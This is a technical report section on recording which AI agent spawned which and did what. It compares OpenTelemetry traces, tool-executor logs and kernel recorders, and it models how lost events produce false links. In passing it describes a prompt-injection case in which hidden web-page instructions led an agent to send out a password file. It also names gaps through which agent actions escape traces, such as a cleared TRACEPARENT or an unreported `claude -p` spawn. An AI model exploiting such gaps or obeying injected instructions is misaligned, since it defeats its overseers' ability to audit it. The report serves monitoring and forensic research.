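Many orchestrators report their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such reports. Its basic record is the *span*, which contains one operation's name, start and end times, and other details called attributes. Each span also contains its own ID and the ID of its *trace*, a set of related spans. Every span except the first in a trace normally contains the ID of its parent span too.

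OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for the operations of AI agents. Together with the related conventions for model calls, it covers these:

| Operation | What the span describes |
|---|---|
| `create_agent` | Creating an agent, usually on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent`, client | Calling an agent on a remote service |
| `invoke_agent`, internal | Running an agent inside a local framework |
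| `invoke_workflow` | Running a workflow |
| `plan` | A planning step |
| `execute_tool` | Running a tool |
| `chat` | A request to a chat model |

The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 first separated client and internal `invoke_agent` spans. `create_agent` is mainly for remote services, although its name suggests that it would record a spawn edge. A sub-agent such as B, which exists only in the orchestrator's memory, would more likely first appear in an internal `invoke_agent` span.

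An agent span can carry a name, a description, a version and an agent ID. The ID doesn't necessarily identify a single agent instance. OpenTelemetry's example looks like the ID of a saved OpenAI assistant, which many conversations can share. The AI company TinyFish likewise interprets these attributes as showing which software ran, not who started it. If the orchestrator created B and C from one definition, they might have the same name and ID. Honeycomb, which sells software for examining traces, recommends giving each agent in a multi-agent workflow a unique name.

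The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August their status was still "Development" and the repository had no official release. Software that already followed version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. Two orchestrators that both use OpenTelemetry can therefore describe the same event differently.

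Someone also has to add the instrumentation to each framework. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this means finding places to attach the code, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the output and keeping up with later changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

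### From a parent span to a spawn edge

If process 400 followed the conventions, the two sub-agents might produce this tree:

```
invoke_agent A
    chat
    execute_tool start_agent
        invoke_agent B
            chat
            execute_tool shell
    execute_tool start_agent
        invoke_agent C
            chat
            execute_tool shell
```

A program can extract the spawn edges by starting at each `invoke_agent` span and following the parent IDs upwards until it reaches another `invoke_agent` span. From B's span, it passes through an `execute_tool` span and reaches A's span. It can then record that A started B and that the tool call between them triggered this.

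The same method distinguishes the two identical shell commands. The nearest agent above the first command is B, and the nearest above the second is C. But the tree doesn't show which command ran in shell 501, because these spans contain no PIDs.

The method relies on the parent span belonging to the agent that spawned the new one, and it doesn't always. tianpan.co's *Agent Identifiability* (2026) points out that the conventions have no field for the parent agent or for why it started another. The parent span shows which function called which. If agent B fails and the orchestrator retries, the second attempt can appear beside the first with the same parent, as though agent A had asked for two agents.

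Nesting can also suggest a delegation that never happened. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry contributor Krishnachaitanyakc argued in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans* that nesting shows only that one agent ran during another's run. The second agent may have started for an unrelated reason. The proposed attribute would be `agent` if another agent delegated the work and `direct` if a user, a scheduled job or ordinary program code started the agent. Several frameworks already have the information needed to set it. In Google's Agent Development Kit, for instance, an agent delegates by calling a tool named `transfer_to_agent`.

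This attribute would help when a single parent delegates, but authority can come from more than one source. Surapani and colleagues separate the graph of who gave authority to whom from the graph of where information came from, and note that delegation can branch and merge. A span has only one parent, so the span tree alone can't show that C was acting for two agents at once.

A spawn edge can also be lost when work passes between parts of a program. If A puts a task in a queue and a worker thread picks it up later, the code has to pass the trace ID and parent span ID along with the task. Otherwise the sub-agent's spans may start a new trace that isn't linked to A. BEEP has to detect the same kind of hand-off inside web servers.

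### What agent software exports

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export traces that link each user prompt to the model requests and tool executions it causes. According to Anthropic, this feature is in beta and off by default, and users turn it on by setting two environment variables. Investigators will therefore have these traces only if someone turned the feature on before the incident.

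When Claude Code runs a shell command, a span named `claude_code.tool.execution` covers the execution. The name is Claude Code's own, so software that searches for the standard `execute_tool` name would need an extra rule. With context propagation turned on, Anthropic says, Claude Code also gives each command an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. Its value follows a W3C format with four parts:

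`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first part is the format's version, the second is the trace ID, the third is the parent span's ID, and the last contains flags, one of which shows whether the caller is recording the trace. If the command exports its own spans, they appear under the span for the tool execution.

An orchestrator that did this for B and C would start shells 501 and 502 with different span IDs in their environments, even though the command text was the same. But a developer can override the variable with a fixed value, which would give both shells the same ID.

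OpenClaw, another agent system, lets a program attach the same kind of value, a `traceparent`, to a request it sends to the gateway. OpenClaw then keeps the spans for the agent, its model calls and its tool executions in the caller's trace. If the caller is itself an agent, its trace can continue through the request.

Other software has the spans but not the parent links. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, an issue on Drupal's AI modules, proposes giving related spans a common conversation ID. It postpones making a sub-agent's spans true children of the caller's, because that would change the shape of traces that existing dashboards use. A conversation ID would show that A, B and C took part in the same conversation, but not which of them started the others.

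### Gaps in a trace

A single `invoke_agent` span can record when a sub-agent starts and stops, but OpenTelemetry software normally exports a span only after it ends. If process 400 crashed while B was working, B's finished model requests might already be in the log, but B's own span would be missing. The requests would then refer to a missing parent, like the orphan nodes in a system-call graph.

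Sampling also leaves gaps, because many installations save storage by keeping only some of their traces. They may decide which to keep when a span begins. OpenTelemetry's list of attributes that should be available at that moment for `create_agent` includes the operation, the provider and the model, but not the agent's ID. A sampling rule could therefore keep every agent creation, but might be unable to select one particular agent.

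Sampling is poorly suited to provenance, because the owner of a damaged file needs the trace of one particular run, which sampling may have discarded. It works well for measuring typical delays, since the discarded traces resemble the ones kept.

### A runtime that marks missing evidence

*Agent libOS* describes a prototype that handles agents much as an operating system handles processes. Each agent has an ID, a status, a memory, a set of tools and permissions, a budget and a list of children. The agents run on worker threads inside a Python program. The runtime treats spawn, fork, exec and exit as explicit changes of state and stores parent-child relations, so nobody has to infer from nested spans which agent spawned another.

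The runtime checks the permissions in these records before each operation, and a parent can't give a child more permissions than it has itself. The runtime also counts a child's resource use against both the child and all its ancestors.

Agent libOS is most useful here for how it records uncertainty. Before it sends a command to the shell, it stores a record of what it is about to do, and afterwards it stores the outcome. If the runtime crashes in between, it uses these records when it restarts:

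| What the runtime finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No stored intention | Concludes that it never sent the command |
| An intention, with proof that sending had not begun | Cancels the intention |
| An intention, and sending may have begun | Marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the command |

A request may have taken effect even if no reply arrived. The runtime can sometimes find out by asking the service for a receipt. Otherwise the record marks the outcome as unknown, so an investigator can see that it still needs checking. An ordinary trace would have had no such marker for the crash in process 400.

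The runtime also keeps a list of what went into each model request. For every stored item, the list shows whether the runtime copied, shortened, summarised or omitted the text. It also includes the reason for any omission, such as a lack of space or permission. If B deleted a file despite a warning in its notes, the list would show whether the model had received the warning.

Agent libOS calls the evidence for an operation complete when all the required records and links exist. This definition is narrower than completeness for a capture layer because it covers only operations that go through the runtime. Completeness in this sense also doesn't prove that the records are true, and an administrator with database access can change them.

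The Agent libOS prototype passed all 33 of its deterministic safety tasks, but these mainly tested whether it blocked forbidden actions and provide little evidence of how well its records would support an investigation. Agents written for other frameworks would have to move to Agent libOS to benefit, and it has no built-in OpenTelemetry export for sharing records with other tools.

### Recording from inside or at the boundary

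All the recorders so far depend on code inside the orchestrator. Wang and colleagues' survey calls this *integrated instrumentation*, which uses hooks, wrappers or callbacks in the agent's framework. The alternative is *boundary interception*, which captures traffic where it leaves the agent for a tool, a gateway, another protocol or the operating system. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice for scientific computing, where a recorder can add code to a task or watch the databases, message queues and file systems the task uses.

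The survey by Wang and colleagues found that most agent-logging research uses integrated instrumentation, because the framework already holds the agent's context. Boundary interception covers programs that nobody has instrumented, but someone then has to work out which agent caused each event. Only a few of the surveyed systems combined the two. The survey also found that logs record individual model and tool calls more consistently than interactions between agents, including spawn edges.

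These findings cover research systems and may not hold for commercial products, because the survey excluded industrial documentation without enough technical and experimental detail.

### What a request to the model contains

For model traffic, the boundary is the model runtime or a *gateway*, a server that receives requests from many programs and forwards them to one or more model providers. According to TrueFoundry's Wang, a gateway can record such details as the model requested, the model that answered, the delay, the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) and the outcome. It can record these for every request that passes through it, even if the orchestrator has no instrumentation.

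Providers have begun to export such records too. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces from the company's model interface, software development kits and Claude Managed Agents. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that the feature entered public beta in October. If a provider runs both the agent loop and the model, its records could cover both the orchestrator and the model runtime.

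An ordinary request contains a model name, some instructions, the message history, a list of tools and a few settings. The model can produce a response without the information that A started B, so the request doesn't identify a parent agent unless the caller adds one.

The orchestrator could add a `traceparent` to each of B's requests, and the gateway could store it. Someone could then use the span ID in the gateway's record to look up the span in the orchestrator's trace and find the agent. But an orchestrator without instrumentation has no span to refer to, so this doesn't work when the gateway is the only recorder.

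### Guessing spawn edges from requests

If requests carry no added identifier, an analyst can still look for links between agents by comparing the text of requests and responses. Suppose the gateway forwards a response to A that contains a `start_agent` call with the task "Update the sales report". A moment later, it receives a request with a new message history that begins with the same words. The analyst can reasonably infer that A started the agent that sent this request.

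In a small system this might often work. It becomes unreliable when different events produce the same pattern:

| What reaches the gateway | A new agent could explain it | So could something else |
|---|---|---|
| A request that begins with the same text as A's | B received a copy of A's history | A took another turn, or another user ran the same program |
| Two identical requests | A started two agents with the same task | The orchestrator retried after a timeout |
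| A short history that contains a summary of A's work | A gave the summary to B | The orchestrator shortened A's own history |

An orchestrator usually sends the same instructions and tool descriptions at the start of many requests, so providers cache the processed text. The OpenTelemetry conventions include a count of the tokens read from this cache. A high count means that an earlier request began with the same text, but it doesn't show that the earlier agent started the later one, because two unrelated sessions of the same program could produce the same count.

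An analyst who counts every request as a new agent will add extra agents to the graph when requests are retried, while one who merges every identical pair will miss some agents. Timing helps only a little in telling retries from new agents, because an orchestrator can start two agents within milliseconds of each other or wait before a retry. Agent libOS avoids the problem by recording each set of attempts as one logical call, which it can do because it makes the attempts itself.

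The third row results from *context compaction*. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when A's history grows too long, the orchestrator may replace the older messages with a summary. A's next request then no longer begins like its previous one, so an analyst might mistake it for the first request of a new agent. Orchestrators also often give a new sub-agent a summary of the work so far, so an analyst might mistake the sub-agent's first request for a continuation of A. Agent libOS records which items it has summarised, while a gateway receives only the resulting text.

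An analyst could reduce these errors by combining clues such as the task description, the list of tools and the time. The result would still be an inference, so a provenance graph should mark it as one and keep it separate from the spawn edges that an orchestrator recorded.

### Effects and agents outside both records

When a tool call runs a program, neither layer records what the program does beyond the text it prints. If B runs `python3 report.py; echo done`, the orchestrator can log the command and its output, and the gateway can record that output when the orchestrator sends it to the model. If the script deleted a file without printing anything, the only output in either record would be "done". Agent libOS checks each operation that passes through its runtime, but once it has allowed a shell command, that command can act with the host user's permissions.

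An agent can also start another without the orchestrator. B might use its shell to run `claude -p`, which starts Claude Code for a single task. The orchestrator would log this as an ordinary command. If the orchestrator had passed on `TRACEPARENT`, the new agent's spans could still join B's trace, because `claude -p` accepts the variable. An interactive Claude Code session ignores it. The link is also lost if a script clears the environment first, which removes `TRACEPARENT` just as it removes `LD_PRELOAD`.

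The scheduled job in Bao and colleagues' example would be harder to trace. The scheduler starts the job an hour later, with its own environment, and the job could itself be an agent. If that agent sent its requests through the gateway, the gateway would record them but not link them to B. If the agent used a model on the same machine or connected directly to a provider, neither the gateway nor B's orchestrator would record it. A recorder in the host kernel could still capture the scheduler starting the program.

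## What do the tool executor and the host kernel know about a new agent?

The tool executor receives a tool call from the orchestrator and starts the process that carries it out. When B requests its shell command, the executor handles both the call's identifier, which the kernel never receives, and the new shell's PID, which the orchestrator's log lacks. If the executor writes both into one entry, an analyst can match B's call to shell 501 without comparing command text or start times.

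The original purpose of the tool-call identifier is to let the orchestrator match each result to its request. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime that applies permission rules to agents' tool calls, also uses it for record-keeping. Model providers represent tool calls in different ways, so the runtime gives each call one stable identifier and uses it to connect the permission decision, execution events, output and any later replay.

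### One entry for B's command

A useful entry for B might contain these fields:

| Field | B's entry | When the executor learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `call-21` | Before the start |
| Agent and parent | B, started by A | Before the start |
| Command | `python3 report.py; echo done` | Before the start |
| Permission | Allowed | Before the start |
| Process | PID 501, with its host and start time | When the shell starts |
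| Result | Exit code 0, with the time | When the shell exits |

C's entry would have `call-22` and PID 502. An analyst could then follow the kernel's record from a damaged file to Python process 503 and shell 501, and look up 501 in the executor's entries to identify B.

The entry includes a start time because Linux reuses PIDs, so 501 may belong to an unrelated program the next day. It includes the host because many machines have a process 501. If the executor runs inside a container, its PID for the shell may differ from the host kernel's, because each container can have its own numbering.

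Many executors would need only a small change to record the PID. In Python, for example, `subprocess.run` returns a command's output and exit code but not its PID, while the lower-level `subprocess.Popen` provides all three.

### What agent software records about tools

Claude Code already exports most of these fields. According to Anthropic, the span for a tool call has the tool-call ID and the ID of the sub-agent that ran the tool. It also has the ID of the sub-agent's parent, unless the main session started the sub-agent directly. Separate child spans cover the wait for permission and the execution, so a command the user rejected doesn't look like one that ran. The command text appears only if an extra setting is on.

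The attributes listed for these spans don't include a PID. A kernel recorder that captures environment variables could partly make up for this, because each shell's `TRACEPARENT` contains the ID of the span for its execution. But programs that the shell runs may fail to export their own spans, because Claude Code removes the settings that specify where to send the data. Anthropic advises setting the destination in the command itself.

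Users can also record tool calls with hooks, which in Claude Code are commands that run at set points in a session and are unrelated to the kernel's security hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows that a hook run before a shell command receives data including the session ID, the tool-call identifier and the command, plus the agent's ID if it runs in a sub-agent. The data has no PID because the shell doesn't exist yet. Another hook runs whenever a sub-agent starts. Users can switch off ordinary hooks but not those an administrator sets through managed settings, so managed hooks are better for an audit record.

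OpenClaw keeps similar evidence on disk. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that an investigator can match each tool call in a session file to its result by their shared identifier. Starting a sub-agent is itself a tool call, `sessions_spawn`, whose record includes the task and the child's session ID. A separate file, `sessions.json`, may identify the parent in a field called `spawnedBy`, so an investigator can sometimes recover the link between parent and child from either file. A tool call that appears in OpenClaw's logs but not in the session transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript.

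### Worker pools, reused shells and remote tools

An entry like B's is easiest to write when the executor starts a new process for every call. Tool servers often keep processes running between calls to avoid the startup delay.

Suppose a server starts worker 610 in the morning, and the worker handles B's call and later C's. The kernel recorded the worker's creation, but that was before either agent existed. Wong and Chen note that, in general, a process serving several actions need not produce a start event for each one. The executor can still record which worker took each call and when the job began and ended. If the worker handles one job at a time, everything it does between those two times belongs to that job. If it handles several at once, the times don't show which job an action belongs to. The single-process web server has the same problem, since its replies all seem to depend on every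 file it has read.

A reused shell causes subtler errors. *Codex App Server* documents a server through which other programs can control Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A client can open a terminal session and later send it more input by quoting a `processId`. This ID identifies the session, and an analyst shouldn't assume that it matches the kernel's PID.

If B and C shared such a session, `python3 report.py` would still create a new process each time, but commands built into the shell, such as `cd` and `echo`, would not. The kernel would record `echo done > status.txt` as a write by the shell, whichever agent sent it. The shell would also keep the `TRACEPARENT` from its first command unless the executor replaced it before every later one, so C's programs could be labelled as B's.

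The entry may also need a field for who requested the command. Codex lets a user run a shell command while an agent is working, and the server attaches the command to the agent's current turn and adds the output to its messages. An investigator who had only the turn and the command could blame the agent for something the user did. This matters particularly because, according to OpenAI, such commands run outside the sandbox with full access.

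If the tool runs on another machine, local evidence can show that the client made a call but not what the server did, as Wong and Chen note. The remote executor can record the PID on its own machine, but it can link that PID to B only if the request carries an identifier that leads back to B's call.

Some agent software sends trace context with its tool calls. Claude Code adds a `traceparent` header when it calls tool servers over HTTP using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* says the software development kit for its Copilot agent can also pass trace context with a tool call. The program that handles the call can then place its own span inside the agent's "execute tool" span. In both cases, the remote side has to store the trace context it receives, and its owner has to be willing to share the log.

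By default, Claude Code stops adding `traceparent` to model and HTTP tool requests when a user sends model requests to an address other than Anthropic's, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` restores the header, and Anthropic says the same setting controls the `TRACEPARENT` variable in shells. An organisation that installs a gateway to get better records of model requests could therefore lose the link between tool calls and processes if it keeps the default.

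The executor's entries can also fail to reach storage. Claude Code normally exports spans every five seconds, and any spans not yet exported are lost if someone kills the process. Anthropic adds that export errors are silent by default, so the agent carries on even if the collector is unreachable. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that B never ran a command.

### When an agent is a process

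The host kernel can record a new agent only if the agent is a new process. *Quine* (2026) describes a design in which every agent is an ordinary process, identified by its PID. An agent creates a child agent with fork, continues in a fresh program with exec, and ends with exit. Every agent runs the same program with different arguments, so an analyst can tell agents from tools by the program's name. For agents built this way, a kernel recorder that captures process creation also captures every spawn edge.

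Other designs give the kernel much less information. Wong and Chen tested their recorder on a group chat built with AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together. All three links from agents to processes in the graph led to the same framework process. This was a single run, but the same result is likely whenever a framework keeps its agents in memory, as process 400 does with B and C.

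One product can use several arrangements. In Claude Code, sub-agents work inside a single session. An application built on the Agent SDK instead starts the whole command-line program as a child process and exchanges messages with it through a pipe. Experimental "teammates" are separate Claude Code instances that message each other. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates run in the main terminal's process by default, but users can give each one its own terminal pane.

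Running teammates in separate panes makes them visible to the kernel, though the parent it records may be misleading. On Linux the panes come from tmux, a program that manages several terminals in one window. A long-running tmux server creates the process in each new pane, so the kernel's parent link leads to tmux instead of the session that requested the teammate. An analyst would have to connect the teammate to that session through the request to tmux. Claude Code keeps a team file with session and pane IDs that would help, but Anthropic says Claude Code deletes the file's directory when the session ends.

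Files can also reveal agents that have no process of their own. Each teammate's mailbox is a file with the agent's name in its path. If a kernel recorder logged process 400 writing to `inboxes/researcher.json`, an analyst could reasonably guess that a teammate called "researcher" existed. But this depends on how one product stores its messages, and it wouldn't help with an orchestrator that keeps everything in memory.

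The kernel is most useful when an agent starts another without notifying its orchestrator. If B's shell runs `claude -p`, the kernel records a fork by shell 501 and an exec of the Claude Code program, with its command line. The parent link remains even if a script has removed `TRACEPARENT`. But the kernel records only a process start, so whoever reads the record has to know that the program is an agent. An agent written in Python might appear only as the Python interpreter running a script with an unfamiliar name.

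The recorder must also receive events as they happen. Wong and Chen's portable recorder instead checks the list of running processes at intervals, which lets it work on Windows and macOS as well as Linux, but it can miss short processes. They ran each test 30 times. When the recorder checked every 20 milliseconds, it found a child process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 runs. When it checked every 500 milliseconds, it never found that child, and it found one lasting about 260 milliseconds in only 13 runs. A new agent will usually last long enough to be found, since it has to wait for a model, but many of the commands it runs will not.

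Frequent checking also increased running time. Wong and Chen measured median increases of 62% to 409% on three workloads that created many files and child processes.

### Three ways to start an agent

The table compares three ways a new agent can start. "Seen" means the layer handles the event and can record the edge directly. "Inferable" means the layer has indirect evidence of the edge, and "invisible" means it normally has none.

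| Layer | Inside the orchestrator's process | Child process, such as `claude -p` from B's shell | Remote agent service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Seen | Inferable from the command | Seen if the framework marks the call as an agent call, otherwise inferable |
| Model runtime | Inferable from the requests | Inferable if both agents use the same runtime | Inferable if both agents use the same runtime, otherwise invisible |
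| Tool executor | Inferable from the agent ID on later tool calls | Inferable from the command, with the shell's PID | Inferable if the call goes through it |
| Local host kernel | Invisible | Seen as a process start | Invisible, apart from a network connection |

Several entries depend on the design. The executor observes the new agent directly if `start_agent` is a tool it carries out itself, or if it launches a command-line agent without a shell in between. For a remote agent, the other machine's kernel might record a new process, but only if the service starts one for each agent.

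"Seen" in the kernel's row refers only to the edge from shell 501 to the new program. The executor has to supply the edge from B to shell 501, so neither layer alone has the complete path from B to an agent that B started in its shell.

### Following an agent's files

A kernel recorder can also follow what an agent leaves behind. *Agent-Warden*, from September 2026, describes a recorder that uses eBPF to mark the agent's process and then spread the mark to the processes and files it influences. It has four rules:

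| Rule | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Process derivation | A marked process creates a child or loads a new program | The child receives the mark, and a process that loads a new program keeps it |
| Process to file | A marked process writes to a regular file | The file receives the mark and keeps it if someone renames it |
| File to process | An unmarked process reads from a marked file | The process receives the mark |
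| Exit | A marked child process ends | The parent receives the mark |

If *m*(*x*) is 1 when *x* has the mark and 0 when it doesn't, every rule is the same calculation. An event that carries influence from *u* to *v* changes the mark on *v* to

*m*(*v*) OR *m*(*u*)

For a write, *u* is the process and *v* the file; for a read, they swap places. The recorder also sends each event to user space, where another program builds the graph.

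The recorder changes a mark only after an operation succeeds. It runs when the kernel function returns and ignores reads and writes that move no bytes. It therefore leaves out writes that pass the permission check and then fail, which a recorder at the security hooks would include.

The exit rule is deliberately broad because agents often start a short-lived process to do one job, and the rule keeps that process connected to its parent. The parent may never have used the child's output, so the resulting edge does not show that data passed between them.

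The recorder has two versions. Warden-Hash keeps its marks in an eBPF map indexed by PID, which works on older kernels. Warden-Local attaches the marks to the kernel's process and file objects, as ProvBPF does.

### A trace that ended and a record that continued

The main test in *Agent-Warden* passed data from an agent to an unrelated program through a file:

1. The agent, process 1001, started a script, process 1002.
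2. The script wrote a temporary file called `intermediate_config.tmp`.
3. The script ran `mv`, process 1003, which renamed the file `target_cpuinfo`.
4. A separate monitoring script on the same machine, process 1005, started `cat`, process 1004, which read the renamed file.

The agent also sent traces to Langfuse, which records what agent software does. Langfuse's trace ended with the instrumented agent and did not connect it to the monitoring script. The kernel record continued through the rename to `cat`, even though no chain of parent processes led from `cat` back to the agent.

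Langfuse can connect programs that pass a trace ID to each other, but an ordinary file has no standard place for one, and nobody had instrumented the monitoring script. Application tracing stops when a program outside it picks up an agent's file, so the result doesn't mean that Langfuse malfunctioned.

The developers ran the test 30 times for each version of the recorder on each of two machines, one x86-64 and one ARM64. They inspected every graph by hand, and all 120 contained the complete chain. In one case, a program read an agent's file tens of seconds after the agent had finished its main work, and the recorder still made the connection.

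The perfect score is good evidence that the software applies its rules consistently. But the task was scripted and the developers knew in advance which graph their rules should produce, so the score doesn't show how often real agents pass data this way, or how many misleading connections the rules would create on a busy machine.

To measure overhead, the developers repeated a cycle of process creation, file access and renaming 1,000 times per run. The recorder increased running time by 0.2% to 1.1% on the x86-64 machine and by 3.5% on the ARM64 machine. On x86-64 the variation between runs was larger than the increase, so the true overhead there could be close to zero. The tests measured running time and processor use but not lost events, which were the main weakness of other kernel recorders under load.

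### What the marks miss, and where they spread too far

According to its developers, the recorder misses file changes made through memory mappings and operations made through `io_uring`, Linux's interface for asynchronous input and output. It doesn't yet cover pipes, local sockets, shared memory or network connections. Prompts are out of scope, so the graph can't show why an agent wrote a file.

The lack of pipes is a significant gap for agents, because an executor usually collects a shell's output through a pipe. The exit rule partly fills this gap by adding an edge from shell 501 to process 400 when the shell ends, but it would add the same edge if the shell had printed nothing.

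Marks on files can also disappear, because Warden-Local attaches them to the kernel's in-memory copy of each file's metadata. Linux may discard that copy when memory runs low and always loses it at a restart.

Marks can also spread too far. In Bao and colleagues' example, an agent adds an entry to the job scheduler. If the scheduler's main process then read the marked file, it would receive the mark, and so would every job it started afterwards, including harmless ones. The exit rule could spread a mark even more widely. When a process's parent ends first, Linux assigns it a new one, often the service manager systemd. The developers acknowledge that the exit rule may then mark systemd instead of the original parent. Under the recorder's rules, every service that systemd started later would inherit the mark. AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues' recorder, limits this kind of spread by starting a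 new label with each independent prompt.

The marks can't separate B from C, because the recorder keeps one mark for a whole process, even if the process has several threads. Process 400 therefore has the same mark whichever agent it is working for. Shells 501 and 502 both inherit that mark, as do the two Python processes and the files they write, so an analyst would still need the executor's entries to tell the two agents' files apart.

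## How reliably can records from two layers be joined?

If the executor logs both the tool-call identifier and the shell's PID, an analyst can join the two records with a lookup. Few recorders do this yet, and even Claude Code's detailed spans have no PID. Without the PID, an analyst can infer the link from indirect evidence, use a recorder that has the kernel propagate a label from the model traffic to whatever the agent touches, or have each new process receive an identifier when it starts.

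### Inferring the link from ancestry, time and text

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a recorder that infers links without any changes to the agent. It works in four steps:

1. eBPF programs attach to the functions that an encryption library uses to send and receive data. They read each model request before encryption and each response after decryption.
2. Other eBPF programs record process starts, file opens and network connections, but only for the agent and its descendants.
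3. A user-space program links responses to these events.
4. A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether the agent's behaviour looks suspicious.

The third step relies on three clues: the process descends from the agent, the event follows the model's response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and the event's arguments contain something from the response, such as a file name or command.

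When one agent runs one command at a time, these clues will usually point to the same process. In the two-sub-agent example, none of them distinguishes the two shells, because both have the same parent and command and almost the same start time.

The time window can also fail with a single agent. If a user takes ten seconds to approve a command, the shell starts long after the window has closed. A test suite may open a file several minutes into its run. Process ancestry still links that event to the agent, but timing no longer shows which response led to it.

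Joining records by matching text assumes that the command reaches the program unchanged. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying recorded shell calls and capturing what each program along the way received. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12% of the 7,491 calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. The problem is much smaller on Linux, where AgentSight runs. Commands passed to Bash as an argument arrived intact in all of about 167,000 calls, although OpenHands and SWE-ReX, two agent systems that rewrite commands first, changed some.

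Comparing text can also miss a true match, because a shell can interpret two different strings the same way. Yang and colleagues tested 35 pairs of equivalent strings, and text comparison wrongly reported 15 of the pairs as different.

Three coding tasks with Claude Code took 0.4% to 4.9% longer with AgentSight recording, or 2.9% on average, but each task was run only three times with the recorder and three times without.

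Zheng and colleagues also present three case studies:

- A web page with hidden instructions led an agent to send the system's password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack.
- An agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. The second model recognised the loop.
- Six Claude Code sub-agents worked on one code repository, producing 3,153 events after linking. The record showed them delaying one another by locking files.

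The cases show that a linked record can be useful, but the paper reports no attribution error rate for them. The six sub-agents would have been the best test because they gave AgentSight the most chances to credit one agent with another's work, but the paper doesn't count such mistakes. Its claim that the three clues "definitively establish causal relationships" goes beyond its evidence, and it describes the linking as heuristic when explaining the implementation.

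### Linking only when one process matches

ExecWeave, Wong and Chen's recorder, is more cautious, because its optional matching step never chooses between candidates. For each command that an agent declares, it does the following:

1. It extracts the program's name and arguments. If the shell syntax leaves no single program to look for, it stops.
2. It searches for processes that started, or loaded a new program, after the declaration. The search ends after three seconds, when the tool call reports its result, or at the next declared command, whichever comes first.
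3. It keeps every process whose program or arguments match.
4. If exactly one process remains, it adds a link and marks it as inferred and non-causal. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Each link has a score between 0.80 and 0.95 that depends on the type of match. The score plays no part in the decision and is not a probability, though a reader could easily take 0.95 to mean a 95% chance of being right. ExecWeave's evidence grades are less likely to be misread. They run from A to D, with U for unclassified evidence. An inferred link gets a D, and any finding that relies on it can't have a better grade.

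Wong and Chen tested the rule on artificial event streams where they knew the right answer. When several processes matched, ExecWeave correctly added no link, while a variant that always chose the nearest process in time added false links. When they then removed the true process and left one other match, ExecWeave linked the command to that wrong process, a failure they call *false uniqueness*.

A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did equally well on these tests. The tests therefore support the policy of abstaining, but give no evidence that the more elaborate matching is better.

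False uniqueness could easily affect B and C if both request `python3 report.py`, without the `echo`, at the same instant. If the recorder captures both Python processes, 503 and 504, each call has two candidates and ExecWeave links neither. If the recorder loses the record of 504, ExecWeave links both calls to 503. That link is right for B and wrong for C, but the graph doesn't show which is which.

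A small delay can make this worse. If C's request arrives a few milliseconds after B's, it ends the search for B's process, perhaps before any Python process has started. C's search then finds only process 503, so the only link in the graph is false.

ExecWeave's polling collector often misses short commands, so missing processes are a real concern. The collector's overhead ranged from 62% on the longest workload, which went from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds, to 409% on the shortest, which went from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds. On Linux, ExecWeave can use strace instead of polling, but Wong and Chen report no controlled measurement of that option's overhead.

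### How lost events become false links

A small model can estimate how often false uniqueness would occur. The model is this report's own illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers.

Suppose each tool call starts one process. Other processes that match the same command start independently at a steady rate, so the number that start within the search window follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*. The recorder loses each process start independently with probability *p*, and the matching rule adds a link only if exactly one candidate remains.

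The link is correct if the recorder captured the true process and none of the others. It is wrong if the recorder lost the true process and captured exactly one other. The number of other processes captured has an average of *m*(1 − *p*), so the probabilities are

correct: (1 − *p*) × e<sup>−*m*(1−*p*)</sup>

wrong: *p* × *m*(1 − *p*) × e<sup>−*m*(1−*p*)</sup>

Dividing the second by the sum of both gives the share of links that are wrong:

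wrong share = *pm* / (1 + *pm*)

The first figure in each table cell is this share. The figure in brackets is the share of all tool calls that receive a link, whether or not the link is correct.

| Other matches expected (*m*) | 5% of events lost | 40% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% wrong (87% linked) | 4% wrong (59% linked) | 8% wrong (11% linked) |
| 1 | 5% wrong (39% linked) | 29% wrong (46% linked) | 47% wrong (17% linked) |
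| 5 | 20% wrong (1% linked) | 67% wrong (9% linked) | 82% wrong (33% linked) |

These loss rates are realistic. ExecWeave's collector missed 40% of very short processes even at its shortest polling interval, and several kernel recorders lost over 90% of events in stress tests.

The bottom row shows that a lossy record can mislead. With five other matches and little loss, the rule almost always finds several candidates and adds no link. At 90% loss, it links a third of the calls because most of the competing candidates are missing from the record, and about four in five of those links are wrong. The graph looks more complete than it would with a good recorder because it has more links.

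If the recorder loses nothing, *p* is 0 and the model predicts no wrong links, assuming the rule always accepts the true process. If the parser misreads the command, or the process starts after the window closes, the effect is the same as losing the true process.

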